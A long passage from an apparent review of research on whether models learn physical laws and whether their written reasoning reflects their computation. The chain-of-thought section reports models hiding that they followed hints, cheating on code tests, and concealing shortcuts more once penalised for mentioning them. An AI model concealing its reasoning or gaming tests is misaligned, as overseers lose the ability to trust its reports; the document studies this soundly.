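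Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of another model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, in 243 NewtonBench runs. In 15.7% of the runs, the model kept a belief after recognising evidence against it. We would expect this error if a remembered law was hard to give up, although a model can also keep a wrong guess of its own. In 25.1% it made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 16.9% it explored too narrowly. Tracking hypotheses and evidence raised the model's accuracy from 46.6% to 60.9% without teaching it any physics, so a large part of the difficulty lay in how it searched and used its results.

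Models can also find a good formula and then fail to submit it. Huang and colleagues took the formulas that models had tried before submitting and scored them on part of the real data. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt scored an average of 14 points higher for fit than the formula it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

A more direct test of memory needs a suitable control. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one scene with ordinary physics and changes one law in each of the others. The ordinary scene shows whether a model can handle the setting at all. But a model could recall the ordinary law without searching for it, so a higher score there would not show that memory caused its failures in the other scenes.

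A better control would keep the altered law but remove the physical terms from the prompt, for example by calling the masses and distance in the gravity task "input A", "input B" and "input C". If accuracy rose, the familiar law had probably been misleading the model, whereas a fall would mean that knowing the subject had been helping it search. *PhysGym*, a set of interactive physics tasks, is designed to vary how much prior knowledge the model receives, so it could support this kind of comparison.

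### Data that obey a law too well

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (November 2026), Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua reversed the task by having a language model write a program to generate measurements from a short circuit containing diodes. They then compared the numbers with real measurements and with the laws of the circuit. They argue that language models cannot produce valid data beyond a "novelty horizon" set by their training.

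One check used Ohm's law, which makes resistance equal to voltage divided by current. In the real data, the recorded resistance typically differed from this value by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are imperfect. In the generated data, the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, about the size of a computer's rounding error. Such a small difference is a useful sign that somebody invented the data, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the law. The program probably calculated one column from the other two, which is formula derivation, and left out the measurement noise.

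A more serious failure occurred when the researchers gave the model the full experimental procedure. All the generated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes to change the circuit's behaviour.

The study also compared the data with a "Modified Ohm's Law", in which current depends exponentially on resistance. This is not a textbook law, and Kimuya and colleagues themselves list serious limits, including predictions that diverge over long durations. Disagreement with it is therefore weak evidence that data are physically impossible.

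The results come from one model and one circuit, far too few to establish a limit on all language models. Generating realistic measurements is also a different task from finding a law in real ones. A model could fail to imitate a sensor's noise and still work out from an experiment that gravity has an exponent of 1.5.

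## Adding two numbers: the stated method and the computed one

A model can be asked how it arrived at an equation or a method, but its description may not match what it computed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compared the two for a simple sum. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the network appears to have used a different method.

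### Two paths to 95

The network computed the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. On one path, it combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. On the other, it used the numbers' last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ended in 5. Late in the network, the two results combined to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. The method doesn't need carrying, because the estimate already accounts for both numbers in full.

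Claude's account was partly right. Claude does seem to have memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but the account was wrong about carrying, which requires adding the ones before the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch exists because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. Claude also gave the account after the answer, so the account cannot have helped produce it.

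### Tracing the paths and testing them

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a replacement model to imitate the neurons' output using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. To learn what the arithmetic features did, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a chart of these sums, a feature that responds to a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to last digits appears as a grid.

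The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, dropped the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from the question to the answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They tested this hypothesis by changing the features' activity in Claude itself.

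Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Claude answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the graph doesn't predict every result exactly.

Claude also uses the same last-digit feature outside arithmetic questions. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

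However, the answers 98 and 1998 are not evidence against carrying, because a model that misread the 6 as a 9 and then carried correctly would also get 98 (39 + 59). Changing the last digits to a pair that needs no carry, such as 2 and 1, would be more informative. Column addition would then give 83, while the two-path method would keep its estimate of about 92 and give 93.

Suppressing each path separately gives better evidence against column addition. Suppressing the last-digit path hardly affected the estimate of 92, and suppressing the estimate didn't affect the last-digit path. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column, so the two paths should not be so independent.

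The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they don't show why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another. The method could have missed a carrying step, so the evidence that the two paths exist is stronger than the evidence that Claude did no carrying.

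### Many rules or one algorithm

Two other studies of addition have titles that seem to contradict each other. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that models use a "bag of heuristics". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that models use an algorithm called the Clock. Both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with versions of Llama 3, so they partly describe the same networks.

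To find the neurons that affect the answer, Nikankin and colleagues replaced part of a model's activity on 226 − 68 with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the answer's probability changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Several such rules together make 158 more likely, though none determines the answer alone.

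The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure is slightly inflated, because they chose the types after looking at the neurons and counted any overlap above 60% as a match. Their causal tests are more convincing. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

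Kantamneni and Tegmark first found that a model represents a number in a way that resembles a position on four circles and a straight line. Each circle works like a clock face, and the four faces have 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. On the ten-mark clock, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Turning the hand 6 marks from zero and then 9 more leaves it at 5. On the hundred-mark clock, turning it 36 marks and then 59 more leaves it at 95.

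The hundred-mark clock would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but its marks are only 3.6° apart, so an imprecise reading gives only the approximate size of the sum. The marks on the ten-mark clock are 36° apart, so an imprecise reading can still give the last digit. Together, the two clocks provide much the same information as Claude's two paths.

To check that GPT-J used this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the activity that the right number produces in the model. This raised the score of the correct answer. They repeated the test with simplified versions of the activity to see how much of the effect each preserved.

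| Activity inserted | Rise in the correct answer's score | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.34 | 100% |
| Four circles and a line | 7.21 | 86% |
| Four circles only | 6.83 | 82% |
| General statistical summary with nine components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The circles and line did better than a general summary that also used nine components. A version fitted to numbers in a scrambled order had no effect, which suggests that the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. But the circles worked less well than the general summary for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, so they may be only part of how the model represents numbers.

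Both studies found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, and that later layers turn them into an answer. Both also found neurons with periodic activation patterns. For instance, a neuron that is active for even numbers is both one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules and a reading from a clock with two marks.

Studies disagree about how well one procedure explains a model's internal activity during addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses a procedure called the Clock. When they replaced the inputs to the important neurons with the values the Clock predicted, the model kept about 75% of its performance. They could not isolate the step that turns the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

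Whether a collection of rules counts as an algorithm depends partly on how reliable it is. A table of last digits and an estimate that is always within 5 of the true sum would add every pair of two-digit numbers correctly, including pairs absent from training. That is a general procedure within its range, though it isn't the method taught in school. The actual models are less reliable. On the 10,000 sums, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time and GPT-J 80.5%. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had slightly more relevant rules for the sums it got wrong than for those it got right, but together those rules gave the correct number less support.

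An estimate within 5 of the true sum can be off by about 5% when the sum is near 95, but only by about 0.0005% when it is near 950,000. Carrying is no harder at the sixth digit than at the second, so as numbers get longer, a model that combined an estimate with a last digit should lose accuracy much faster than one that carried. Neither study tests this, because both used only numbers that the models read as a single token. A model that reads each digit separately would need extra steps and might add differently.

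Wrong answers to well-chosen sums could provide some evidence without examining the network's internals. An answer of 85 to 36 + 59 could come from a forgotten carry or from a low estimate. Adding 42 + 31 involves no carrying, so an answer of 63 or 83 would point to a bad estimate.

### When the writing does some of the work

In a long reasoning trace, the model reads its earlier lines before writing the next one. If Claude wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, it might then use the carry to get the answer. So the addition result shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong, but not that written reasoning is generally irrelevant to the answer.

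Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of trace in the same model. To work out the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the attribution graph showed that it had computed this. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, multiplied by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand, and Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.)

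A simpler test, which anyone can run without access to the network's internals, confirmed the difference. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, Claude's reasoning about the cosine always ended at the new suggestion, while its answer to the square-root problem remained correct.

Chen and colleagues used a similar design on a larger scale in the study behind Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. The Japanese science site 科学なるほど新聞, in *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in an average of 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's traces were about 1.4 times longer when they left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Claude often went through the options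 one by one, as if it had reached the answer that way.

Following a hint takes no calculation, however, so the models did not need their traces to give the hinted answer. Traces may be more reliable when the problem is too hard to solve without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that support this, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a task's difficulty affects whether the trace plays a causal role. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces even on standard test questions without planted hints, though less often in models trained to reason at length.

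Even a useful trace can continue after the model has settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems and compared when the answer formed in the activations with when it appeared in the text. These times often differed, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after the answer had formed. The models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the measure could miss an answer that the network stored in an unexpected form. Still, the result means a formula written late in a trace may be a justification for a number the model already had.

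Traces can still be useful evidence. 科学なるほど新聞 also describes an OpenAI study of models that cheated on tests of their code. A monitor given only the models' actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one also given their reasoning caught 95%. But training can weaken this evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised a model for writing about its shortcuts. During the run, the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

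Some newer models may also do more of their reasoning outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a press report that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual written sequence. If the report is right, Astra's written reasoning would show less of its computation.

### What agreement between raters establishes

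Two people and GPT-4o would presumably all classify Claude's account of 36 + 59 as column addition, even though the network did not compute the sum that way. Similarly, the close agreement between Jang and colleagues' human raters and GPT-4o shows that they read GPT-5.2's traces consistently, but not that the traces describe the computation.

The comparison with addition is a little unfair. GPT-5.2 wrote its traces before it answered, and it probably needed much of what it wrote, because many of the science problems required logarithms or several steps of algebra, which are hard to do in a single step. But a necessary trace can still leave out something important, such as a sign or a rule of thumb that the model took from the examples.

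*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of a trace. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Claude's trace about the cosine was incomplete because it left out the user's suggestion. A trace must have all three properties to be labeled a "formula derivation", because the formula has to produce the answer without unstated influence from the examples.

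### Changing the formula and watching the answer

Researchers can check some of this by editing a trace. Suppose a model is solving the drug problem for *t* = 10 and writes y = 100·exp(−0.1t). The researcher stops it there, changes the formula and lets it continue. If the researcher waited until the model had written the result, it could copy that number.

| Edit to the trace | Answer if the model uses the written formula | Answer if it ignores the formula |
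|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Same formula in different words | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Rate changed from 0.1 to 0.11 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| Starting amount changed from 100 to 120 | 44.1 | 36.8 |
| Formula replaced by the line 97.17 − 7.45t | 22.7 | 36.8 |

The reworded formula is a control. If the answer changes there too, the model is reacting to the interruption or the wording. The model may also correct 0.11, which doesn't fit the patient's readings, and answer 36.8. In that case it has read the formula and worked out the rate again, but the number alone would suggest that it ignored the formula, so the researcher has to read the continuation as well.

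Cutting the trace short tests whether the model needs to write the formula down. If it gives 36.8 when it has to answer before writing any formula, it didn't need to write one, though it may still have used the law internally. If it fails, the missing formula may not be the reason. As *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out, writing a trace also gives a model more computation, and that alone could improve its answer. Replacing the missing text with filler of the same length would help separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the extra computation.

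Neither edit shows whether the examples influenced the answer other than through the trace. The researcher can test this by keeping the trace fixed and changing the examples. In the version of the drug task with ten other patients, the researcher would replace those patients and have the model continue from the same formula and parameters. If the answer changed, the model must have been using the examples in a way the trace left out. This would be a good test of GPT-5.2's extra errors in economics, many of which occurred in traces that GPT-4o had labelled as derivations.

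Earlier studies have used edits of this kind on other tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the model and the task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models in that study could still reach the right answer after such changes. It also reports a criticism that these tests may measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

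That criticism applies to the table above. A model that answers 33.3 after the edit can use a formula it is given, but it may not have relied on its own formula in the original run. The evidence that it did is stronger if the same model also fails when it has to answer before writing the formula. Even then, the edits don't show whether it recalled the law or fitted a curve to the readings.

A more drastic option is to have the model write only the formula and let a calculator compute the number. The answer then has to follow from the formula, so the trace's contribution is clear. But this prevents the model from writing a formula and taking its number from the examples, so the test cannot measure how often it would otherwise do so.

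## Planetary orbits: fitting an ellipse or computing a force

A model that predicts a planet's next position could be continuing a curve through the past positions or computing the sun's pull. If nothing else disturbs the planet, both methods give almost the same answer.

Most of the models in this section are transformers that researchers trained from scratch on lists of positions, not general language models. The training data contained no physics text, so these models have no written law to recall, and the question is which calculation they learned.

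### Two ways to continue an orbit

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. A model using his approach would fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions. It would work out the planet's speed along the ellipse from the rule that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, then move the planet ahead by one time interval.

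Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force. The equation of motion is

d²**r**/dt² = −GM**r**/|**r**|³,

where **r** is the planet's position measured from the sun, *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the sun's mass. The left side is the planet's acceleration. The right side points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. A model using this approach needs only the planet's current position and velocity, which it can estimate from the last two positions. In its simplest form, the calculation is

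next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − (GM**r**/|**r**|³) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the sun's pull over the time interval Δt.

Suppose GM is 1, the planet moves in a circle of radius 1, and its last two positions, 0.2 time units apart, are (1, 0) and (0.9801, 0.1987). A circle is a kind of ellipse, and continuing along this one puts the next position at (0.9211, 0.3894). The force calculation gives (0.9209, 0.3894), a difference of about 0.01% of the orbit's radius.

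Like the exponential curve in the drug problem, the ellipse extrapolates as well as the law does until something changes. If a collision altered the planet's velocity, the old ellipse would be wrong, but the force calculation would need only the new velocity.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. Its method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model learns new tasks. A few examples don't determine the answer for every other case, so a learner has to guess. Its inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some guesses over others. If a model organises orbits by their physical state, its guesses should depend on that state, whatever the new task is.

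The researchers first choose the state that the model's predictions should depend on. They then create a small dataset in which the outputs are a function of that state, fine-tune a copy of the model on it, and record the copy's predictions for new inputs. They repeat this with many datasets, starting from the original model each time. Finally, they check which inputs tend to receive similar predictions.

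The method is easiest to follow when there are only a few states. In one task, a counter starts at the first of five positions and moves left or right. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position, so they lead to the same state. Each dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. Two measures summarise the predictions:

- R-IB (respecting state) measures how often the model gives the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same state.
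- D-IB (distinguishing state) measures how often it gives different predictions for two sequences that lead to different states.

A model that always predicts 1 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes one state from another, so both measures are needed. Vafa and colleagues scale them so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. In the five-position task, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB, even though its top-ranked next move was always legal.

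A model can score low and still have learned something useful in training. In the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures. An untrained one did better on both (0.71 and 0.84). But when the researchers then trained both to judge which colour had more pieces, the one trained on games reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%.

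### Five formulas for gravity

For the orbit test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted orbits very well, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

The Newtonian state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. For comparison, they fitted an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. If the transformer relied on the state, its predictions for two orbits should have been similar whenever the oracle's were. But it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits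 in similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force. Trained on 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used PySR to look for a formula that matched the predicted forces. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. PySR returned five different formulas for five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five didn't include r. The same procedure recovered the correct law all five times from an oracle's predictions.

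Vafa and colleagues describe the samples as different galaxies and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each. But all five samples were drawn at random from the same fine-tuned model's predictions on the same test set. The five formulas therefore show that no short formula described the model's predictions well, but not that the model switched between laws.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a star, so you can infer very little about the planet's mass from the positions, and the force depends on that mass. The oracle received the masses, but the transformer had only two known force values from each test system in their place.

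Two other results suggest that missing masses are not the whole explanation. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of its mass, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both masses affected the motion. The formula recovered from its predictions was m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

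The transformer could have predicted every orbit in its training data by continuing an ellipse, without learning about forces. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each planet followed an exact ellipse.

### A small test of general language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt described a planet orbiting the sun, listed 450 positions and gave the size of the force at 10 of them. The models had to predict the force at the other positions, but the prompt called the values "outcomes" and did not mention force. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor.

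A model that recognised the inverse-square law could have done well. In the paper's sample prompt, multiplying either of the first two known values by the square of its distance gives about 0.0212. The model could have calculated every other value from that constant.

Even good predictions would not have shown that a model used the law. In the sample prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes only from 27.0 to 25.6 between the first and last positions, so the force rises by about 11%. Drawing straight lines between the known values would probably have been accurate too. A more elongated orbit, with known values only from the part far from the sun, would be a better test, because the force near the sun would be far outside the range of the examples.

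The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025. It also required each model to write out 450 values, so some failures may have come from the length of the task.

### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to find out why the orbit transformer had failed and how to make one learn about force. They simulated single planets around a fixed sun, with GM always 1 and 100 positions per orbit. Their transformers took the coordinates as input in the form of ordinary numbers, whereas the earlier one sorted them into bins.

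They then varied the context length, which is how many past positions the transformer can use. Newton's equation needs only the current position and velocity, so two positions should be enough. An ellipse fitted to noisy positions becomes more accurate with a longer history.

To see what the transformers had computed, the researchers trained linear probes to read two sets of quantities from the activations. The first set was the force's size and its two components. The second was half the ellipse's length, half its width, and a vector for its direction and elongation. The table shows the approximate R² for each quantity at the layer where it was easiest to read.

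| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between those lengths, the force became steadily harder to read as the context grew, and the ellipse became easier. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long one produces a Keplerian model. The transformers with longer contexts were also more accurate when predicting many steps ahead, which the researchers attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

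Since the researchers deliberately changed the context length, this is good evidence that context length affects what a transformer computes. It is weaker evidence about strategy, because both sets of quantities were fairly readable in both cases. Still, the difference between 0.9 and 0.999 means that the typical error in reading the force was about ten times larger with 100 positions than with two.

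### Readable does not mean used

The force and the ellipse both follow from the planet's position and velocity. If GM is 1 and a planet at (1, 0) has velocity (0, 1.2), the force per unit of mass is (−1, 0) and the orbit is an ellipse with a half-length of 1.79 and a half-width of 1.60. A transformer that represents position and velocity therefore has enough information for either strategy.

The force reading does show that the network did some calculation, because the force is a nonlinear function of position and a linear probe cannot compute it from the coordinates alone. But a neural network produces many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and a probe might be able to construct the force from combinations that serve another purpose. Probing an untrained network of the same size would show how much of the result could arise this way.

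A transformer with a context of two positions could still work out the ellipse and continue along it instead of using Newton's method, because two nearby positions and the time between them determine the ellipse when GM is known. The lower R² for the ellipse makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The better long-range predictions don't show whether the transformer fits an ellipse or computes a force, either. A transformer that applies the force law could also predict better from 100 positions than from two, because it could average them to estimate the current velocity more precisely.

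Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, altered the activations of small networks trained to predict the next state of a physical system, to test whether the networks use the quantities they encode. For orbits under inverse-square gravity, a linear probe could read the energy with an R² of 0.80 and the angular momentum with an R² of 0.99. Both stay constant along an orbit, and together they determine the shape of the ellipse.

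The researchers replaced the part of the activations that the probe used with the corresponding part from another orbit. They measured the correlation between the change in the quantity and the change in the predicted next state. The correlation was −0.02 for energy and 0.04 for angular momentum, so the networks didn't seem to use either quantity for the prediction, although they represented both.

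A network may use a quantity even if the correlation is near zero. It may store several copies of the quantity, and Liao and Cao replaced only one direction in the activations. Opposite effects at different points of an orbit could also cancel out. Their networks received the full state as input, so they had less need to compute the orbit's shape than a transformer that receives only positions.

Quantities that can be read from a model's activations sometimes affect its output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports a test on three models that generate video. The researchers used a probe to find the direction in the activations that indicated whether a ball would roll left or right. In all three models, pushing the activations towards "right" could make a ball roll right when it would otherwise have rolled left.

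The same approach could test the two-position transformer. In the circular orbit described earlier, the force calculation puts the next position at (0.921, 0.389). If researchers doubled the force in the activations, the prediction should move to about (0.882, 0.381) if the transformer uses that force, and stay close to the original if it continues an ellipse. If they replaced the ellipse's parameters instead, the prediction should change only if the transformer continues an ellipse. As a control, they could make changes of the same size in random directions to measure how much any disturbance affects the prediction.

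### Changing the force or the motion

Another approach is to change the physics so that the strategies give different predictions. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) shows how much the choice of motion matters. It compares inverse-square gravity with a force that grows in proportion to distance, like that of a spring. If the two forces are equally strong at radius 1, a planet can follow the same circular orbit at the same speed under both. Even a perfect recording of that orbit, however long, could not show which force was acting.

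Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 distinguishes the two laws, because its initial acceleration is 0.25 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. With measurement noise of 0.1, three such releases, each measured once after 0.6 time units, are enough to identify the right law with at most a 1% chance of error.

With the spring-like force, a linear probe could reach a high R² even if the network had calculated nothing. When a spring constant of 1 replaces GM, the force is just the position with its sign reversed, so the probe could read it perfectly from the coordinates.

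A test that separates Kepler's strategy from Newton's needs motion that stops following one ellipse while the force law stays the same. A sudden push halfway through the orbit would provide this. Two positions recorded after the push give a transformer with a 100-position context enough information to estimate the new velocity and apply the force law. If the transformer instead fits an ellipse to the whole history, its predictions should still lean towards the old orbit.

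Such a leaning would show that the transformer depends on the old positions, but it might be using them to estimate velocity. Researchers would therefore need to compare its errors with the exact errors each method would produce. The test also wouldn't work with a context of two positions, because the old positions would drop out of the context whichever method the transformer used.

Researchers could also train new transformers on a force that differs slightly from an inverse-square force. Many of the orbits would then be ellipses that slowly rotate, so no fixed ellipse would fit a long history. If a transformer with a long context still predicted these orbits accurately, it could not be relying on a fixed ellipse. But it might have learned to fit a rotating ellipse, so researchers would still need to intervene on its activations.

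### Did tokenisation cause the negative result?

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the earlier failure to tokenisation, the method of encoding numbers for the transformer. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. The transformer therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from the data.

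The published transformer learned this only partly. When Liu and colleagues examined it, a linear probe predicted a coordinate from its symbol's initial representation with an R² of only 0.86. In smaller experiments with simple waves, R² rose when they used fewer bins or more training data. They argue that a model without a good map of space cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity.

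That argument seems too strong. If the probe counts every bin equally, an R² of 0.86 means a typical error of about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. The transformer's predictions were far more accurate than that, with an R² above 0.9999. It must therefore have recovered the positions more precisely, either in later layers or in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

The bins may have caused a different problem by favouring fitting a curve over calculating from the latest positions. Each bin was about 0.014 times the Earth–sun distance wide, and Neptune moves only about one and a half bins in a week. In the half of the training data with weekly positions, two neighbouring positions would give a very rough estimate of a distant planet's velocity, whereas a longer history averages out the rounding.

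The test itself may also have contributed to the negative result. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and read the force from its activations with a linear probe. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on unfamiliar systems. After full fine-tuning to predict force, the transformer's predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance harder to read from the activations.

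Internò and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset erased physics the transformer had already learned. In their fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass. This could explain the poor results for our solar system, which has only one star. It is a less convincing explanation for the larger test with 10,000 systems, where Vafa and colleagues used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

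The evidence that the unchanged transformer had learned Newton's law is also limited. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and for Venus the correlation fell to about 0.4. The formula that best fit its readings contained a 1/r² term but also needed a complicated sine term. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

The two studies also measure different things. A transformer can contain information about force without using it to learn a new task, and the inductive bias probe is designed to detect whether the transformer uses it. So a high correlation in the unchanged transformer does not refute the negative result, although the damage from fine-tuning makes that result harder to interpret.

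Tokenisation is probably not the full explanation. When Liu and colleagues removed the bins but kept a context of 100 positions, the ellipse was still easier to read than the force. The earlier transformer had an even longer history, up to 1,000 observations per sequence, although these were divided among several planets.

To help separate the causes, researchers could apply the inductive bias probe to four transformers, with contexts of 2 or 100 positions and trained with or without bins. Both transformers without bins should pass if only the bins mattered, and both with two positions should pass if only the context length mattered. Fine-tuning each transformer in several ways would show whether a failure came from what it had learned or from how researchers tested it.

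## Oscillators: which numerical method runs inside a transformer

A weight on a spring is a simpler system than a planet, and there are several standard methods for calculating its next position. Each method computes a different intermediate quantity, so researchers can try to identify which one a transformer uses by looking for these quantities in its activations. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, made an early attempt at this with small transformers trained from scratch.

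### Three ways to take a step

Without friction, the weight's acceleration is −ω²x, where *x* is its distance from the resting point and ω sets how fast it oscillates. Physicists call this system a simple harmonic oscillator. Its state is its position and velocity, (x, v). The state's rate of change is A times the state, where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0).

Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods for moving the state ahead by a time step Δt:

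- A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several recent moments. Its intermediate is AΔt.
- A Taylor expansion starts from the current state and adds smaller and smaller corrections, which involve AΔt, (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on, then stops after a few.
- The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), is what the corrections add up to if they never stop. It is a single matrix that turns the current state into exactly the next one.

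Suppose ω is 1 and the weight is at rest at x = 1. The table gives the next position under each method. The multistep version here uses 1.5 times the current velocity minus 0.5 times the previous velocity.

| Time step | Matrix exponential (exact) | Second-order Taylor | Two-step multistep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995004 | 0.995000 | 0.995008 |
| 1 | 0.5403 | 0.5000 | 0.5793 |

With the short step, a transformer whose predictions are off by 0.001 could be using any of the three methods. The long step separates the methods' predictions, but a more accurate version of a competing method can make them similar again. For example, including the fourth-order correction brings the Taylor prediction to 0.5417. This is a good reason to examine the activations as well as the predictions.

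### What would count as evidence

Kantamneni and colleagues worked out their criteria on an easier task, y = wx. Each series has its own hidden *w*, and the transformer must predict the next *y* from earlier pairs. They proposed four signs that a transformer uses a method with a given intermediate:

1. A probe can read the intermediate from the activations.
2. Transformers that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
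3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing the intermediate in the activations changes the output as the method predicts.

The researchers call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. The third is really another correlation, since they change nothing, but they argue that a network would be unlikely to devote a layer to a quantity it didn't use.

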